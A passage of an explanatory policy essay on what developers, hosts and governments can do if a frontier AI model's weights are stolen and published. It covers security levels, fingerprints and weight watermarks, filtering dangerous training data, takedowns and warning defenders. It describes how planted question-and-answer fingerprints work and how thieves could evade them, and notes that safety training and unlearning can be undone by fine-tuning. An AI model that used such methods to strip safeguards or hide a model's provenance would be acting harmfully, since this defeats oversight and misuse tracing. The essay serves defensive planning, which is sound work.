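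In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had limited how much data could leave its systems and required two people to approve certain actions. It presented these measures as protection against "non-state threat actors", a category that excludes governments, the most capable thieves. In 2026 Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* listed preventing the theft of its models among the company's main aims. But Anthropic wrote in its safety policy that such roadmaps contain public goals, "not hard commitments".

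In August OpenAI announced "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for its more capable models. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company's own rules therefore required stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

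Outsiders can't tell from these announcements how long any of the defences would hold. RAND's level 4 includes regular attempts by the developer's own testers to steal the weights. Published results from such tests, even in outline, would be better evidence than a list of precautions.

Security short of level 5 could prevent many dumps. Level 3 is meant to stop lone hacktivists, disgruntled employees and criminal gangs. The strongest states could get past it, but they have the most reason to keep a stolen model to themselves. Level 3 would do less against a state with skilled hackers but few chips, and such a state might publish the model. Experts disagreed about how much the higher levels add, and some thought level 3 would be enough against every attacker.

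Protecting the developer's research secrets would also help, because a stolen model is harder to run without its code and design. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that these secrets are more difficult to protect than weights, which a company can keep on a few servers. Research secrets also exist in documents, conversations and people's memories. They thought many frontier developers might already meet the two lowest security levels for these secrets, and that reaching the two highest might require government help.

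### Proving whose model it is

The secret passphrase that Banerjee proposed is one kind of fingerprint. The developer makes up, say, ten strange questions and answers, and briefly trains the model to give those answers. Nobody else knows the questions, so the model seems normal to everyone else. If another company's service gives the same answers, it is almost certainly running the developer's model.

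A developer could still recognise its model even if further training erased half of the fingerprint's answers. If an unrelated model had a one in 1,000 chance of giving each of the ten answers, the chance that it would give at least five would be about one in four trillion. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery and colleagues hid 24,576 such question-and-answer pairs in a model with eight billion weights without making it noticeably worse, and found that the fingerprints persisted after ordinary fine-tuning.

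People who fine-tune a model for their own purposes are not trying to remove its fingerprint, but a reseller could try to hide it, for instance by blocking questions that look like nonsense. Tse and colleagues concluded that a determined person can defeat existing marks with some effort, though the marks still make anonymous misuse harder.

A developer can also hide a mark in a model's weights. It picks a million weights and shifts each one up or down by 1% of a typical weight's size, in a secret pattern. To look for the mark, it adds up those weights, flipping the sign of the ones it shifted down. In an unmarked model the total would be close to zero, but in the marked model the shifts add up, and the total is about ten standard deviations from zero. If later training changed every weight at random by as much as a typical weight's size, which would ruin most models, the total would still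 be about seven standard deviations away. A thief could shuffle the order of the model's internal units, which moves the weights around without changing the model's answers, but a developer with the original could usually put them back in order.

A developer hardly needs a mark to identify a model that a thief has published, since it can compare the file with its own copy. Marks are more useful when the developer can only send questions to someone else's service, or when it wants to tell copies apart. If it gives ten customers differently marked copies of the weights, the mark in a leaked copy will show which customer it came from. Meta's torrent contained such an identifier, and Miqu had a watermark. But two customers who compared their copies could find where the marks differ and obscure them.

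Marking each customer's copy differently should deter the customer's employees from leaking it, because investigators would know which customer the copy came from. But the mark identifies only the copy, and the thief might be a hacker who used an employee's account. The developer's main copy would have no customer's mark if someone stole it.

Marks would do little to deter a state. A state that publishes a model to ruin a rival's sales wants people to know whose model it is. It fears proof of who broke in, and that proof has to come from records of the intrusion, as it did in the Sony case. RAND's level 2 requires a log of every sensitive use of the weights, and level 4 protects the logs in hardware so that an intruder can't quietly erase them.

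In the earlier comparison, the state with little computing power gained 200 and lost 80 by publishing the weights, or could sell them for 100. Suppose the loss of 80 came from a 20% chance of exposure and a penalty of 400. If better records raised that chance above 25%, selling would become the better choice. That would prevent the dump, but another government would still get the model. To discourage the theft itself, the developer's government would also need to be able to trace secret sales.

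Marks also fail if a thief trains a new model on the stolen one's answers and releases only the new one. The new model's weights would be different, and it would probably not give the secret answers unless the secret questions were in its training data.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Since anyone with the weights can undo safety training, a more durable approach is to keep dangerous subjects out of the text a model learns from. O'Brien and colleagues tested this for knowledge related to biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models from scratch, with 6.9 billion weights each, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. A word search picked out suspicious documents, and a small classifier model then judged many of these more carefully.

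The researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, roughly 2,250 books of 100,000 words. The models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times better than models given protective treatment only after training, and they did just as well on unrelated tasks. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, but it threw out many harmless documents.

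Methods for removing knowledge after training, often called unlearning, tend to hide it instead. Tse and colleagues cite work in which researchers broke leading methods by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples. If the dangerous material was filtered out of the training data, the model has no hidden knowledge of it to recover, so an attacker has to find the material and train the model on it.

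These results may not hold for a frontier model. Larger models may learn more from fewer examples, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether they would need stricter filtering. A team at Anthropic also reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology by filtering, but one attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss did not work. Filtering seems to work best for removing a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or habits such as politeness.

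A user can also give the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous material supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. A frontier model reads and reasons far better than a model with 6.9 billion weights, so it would probably make better use of a textbook. Filtering still helps against somebody who doesn't know which documents to look for, but much less against a trained biologist.

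Filtering training data is a poor way to keep a model from helping with hacking. Finding a flaw in a program to repair it takes almost the same skill as finding it to exploit it, and developers sell models largely on their programming ability. A developer could remove guides to writing malware, but a model that understands code well could work out much of what they contain. Casper and colleagues call filtering for such closely linked skills an open problem. This gap is serious because hacking is the threat defenders most need time to prepare for after a dump.

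Developers of closed models also have a weak incentive to filter. They can block dangerous requests to their service at little cost, and filtering could lose them customers who are biologists. That loss is certain, but the benefit comes only if somebody publishes the weights. Suppose filtering costs a developer $20 million in lost sales, and the chance of a dump is 2%. Filtering is then worth doing if it would prevent at least $1 billion of harm in a dump. Most of that harm would fall on other people, so a company counting only its own losses would decide against filtering.

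One compromise is to train a filtered model for general use and a second model that includes the missing biology knowledge, kept on a few heavily guarded machines for approved laboratories. Researchers have also tried putting selected abilities into a separate part of a model that the developer can leave out, but so far only at small scale.

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model would make a dump less dangerous, but it might also make one more likely. A hacktivist who hesitated to publish because the model could explain how to make a pathogen would have one less reason to hesitate.

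### Slowing the spread

After a dump, the developer would first ask hosting sites to remove the files. Removing them from Hugging Face would keep out many casual users, because most people look there first. A site can automatically block exact copies by comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. But rounding the weights or fine-tuning the model slightly changes the checksum. To catch altered versions, the site would need to compare a sample of their weights with the original weights, which the developer would have to supply.

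Stokel-Walker's findings about Hugging Face suggest that hosting sites are not used to this kind of policing. Tse and colleagues pointed out that an original model's restrictions often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version. They still regarded hosting sites as one of the main remaining means of control, because the developer has none.

Cloud companies could refuse to offer the stolen model in their catalogues of ready-made models, which would stop most businesses from using it by accident. It would be harder to stop customers who rent a bare machine and load the files themselves. Confidential computing would make it harder still, since the technology that hides a developer's weights from intruders also hides a customer's weights from the cloud company. Providers could check the identity of anyone renting a server large enough for a frontier model, which would give investigators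 a list of names, but criminals would move to providers that didn't check.

The developer could use its fingerprint to find some illegal resellers. It could open accounts with suspiciously cheap services, ask the secret questions and report any service that matches to the company renting it the machines. This would not find a gang that kept the model to itself.

American trade-secret and copyright law does not clearly forbid a company from using a model that somebody else stole and published. Laws on stolen goods may not help either. In 2012 an appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had copied trading software from Goldman Sachs, partly because it held that code taken as pure data was not "goods" under federal law. The court also ruled that the trade-secrets statute did not cover software a company made only for its own use, but Congress closed that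 gap later that year.

Congress could similarly ban the commercial use of weights that a company knows to be stolen, whether or not they are still secret. The ban would mainly affect hosts, software makers and start-ups tempted by a free frontier model. It would reduce the developer's loss, so a state that published the model to hurt the developer would gain less. The law would need an exception for research on the model's dangers.

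None of these steps would stop a private user who already has the file and a suitable machine, because that person doesn't need a hosting site, a cloud account or a contract. Police could prosecute a few of these users, but would have to find them first. A law against mere possession would also threaten people who had downloaded a modified version without knowing where it came from.

### Warning and equipping defenders

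Even if nobody can stop the spread, the developer may be able to give defenders a head start. It already has the machines and software needed to run its model, while outsiders may need days or weeks to run a model whose design is secret. In that time, the developer could give hospitals, utilities and software companies free access through its own service, so they could search their systems for flaws before most attackers could.

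OpenAI has set up something similar for an ordinary release. It planned to give Astra's advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers first and then to more users through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. After a dump, a developer with such a programme could admit more members, while one without it would spend the first days verifying applicants, for example by checking that those claiming to be hospitals really were.

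A developer that gives approved defenders access to its model would need to relax the model's safeguards for them. Otherwise the safeguards will block their work, as they blocked Hugging Face during its investigation. Defenders would also need people to make the repairs, and a small hospital may not have them even with good access to the model.

How much warning a developer gets depends on the thief. Extortionists and some hacktivists threaten before they publish, but a state that only wants to hurt the developer would not. A developer facing a ransom demand could use the days before the deadline to warn defenders privately. Companies usually keep such demands quiet, and a warning to hundreds of organisations would soon become public. The publicity might embarrass the company and end the negotiations, but if the model were dangerous enough, giving the people at risk time to prepare would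 matter much more than the company's secrecy.

### Is anyone prepared?

No government or developer appears to have published a plan for what to do if a frontier model's weights appear online. RAND's study did not cover how to limit harm after a theft. Tse and colleagues recommend that responsibility shift to the wider community of hosts and users when a model already released as open-weight proves too dangerous, but this mostly covers who must act rather than what they should do. Zhang wrote that, for lawful releases, governments regard restricting publication as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

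Existing rules deal mainly with reporting. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it counts the theft of weights as one only if the theft leads to death or injury. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for national legislation, would count any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights. That definition suits a dump better, because a warning is most useful in the days before anyone is hurt.

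A developer may have a private response plan, and publishing the details could help a thief. But hosts, cloud companies and defenders need to know their roles in advance, as well as who can confirm that the file is genuine, how to reach that person at night, and which organisations will get access to the model first. Hosts also need a reliable way to recognise a real takedown request, since a prankster could claim that any popular model was stolen. A developer could publish this much without revealing how it guards its weights.

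Governments could prepare by rehearsing their response to a fictional leak. The exercise would show whether a national cybersecurity agency could reach the right hosting services and utilities over a weekend. It might also settle who decides whether to warn the public, since a developer negotiating a ransom should not make that decision alone.

### Should the developer release a safer version?

A developer whose model is already circulating could publish a safer version for anyone to download. People who want a capable free model would then have a lawful one, with documentation and corrections, and hosts could direct users to it. Programmers who might otherwise improve the stolen copy could work on the official one instead. Mistral did a milder version of this when it tolerated Miqu and soon offered a better model.

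Any safer version the developer released would need protections that users can't undo. If the developer only added safety training, somebody would remove it within days. Protection from filtering the training data would last longer, but the developer would have to train the model again, which could take months. By then open-weight models might have caught up. A developer could release a safer version promptly only if it had trained one before the theft.

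If the developer published its own version of the model, it would also achieve much of what the thief wanted. A state that wanted to destroy the developer's prices would benefit when the developer gave up its remaining customers, including the banks and large companies that had refused to use the stolen copy. A hacktivist could claim that theft had forced a company to open its model, and others might try the same. Criminals would keep using the stolen version because it could do more.

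A developer could instead cut the price of its hosted service. Many people who wanted the stolen model because it was cheap would then have less reason to use it. The developer could still monitor misuse, and it could raise the price again when it had a better model. It would lose revenue, but less than if it gave the weights away. The price cut would not attract people who want a model no company can monitor or switch off. A lawful open-weight model of similar ability would suit them better.

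Releasing a safer version makes most sense when the stolen model is only slightly better than the free ones. The developer would lose little beyond what competitors were about to take anyway, and the official version could draw hobbyists away from copies that strangers had altered. When the main danger is the model's hacking skill, as with Mythos Preview, the developer probably couldn't make a safer version good enough to replace the stolen one.
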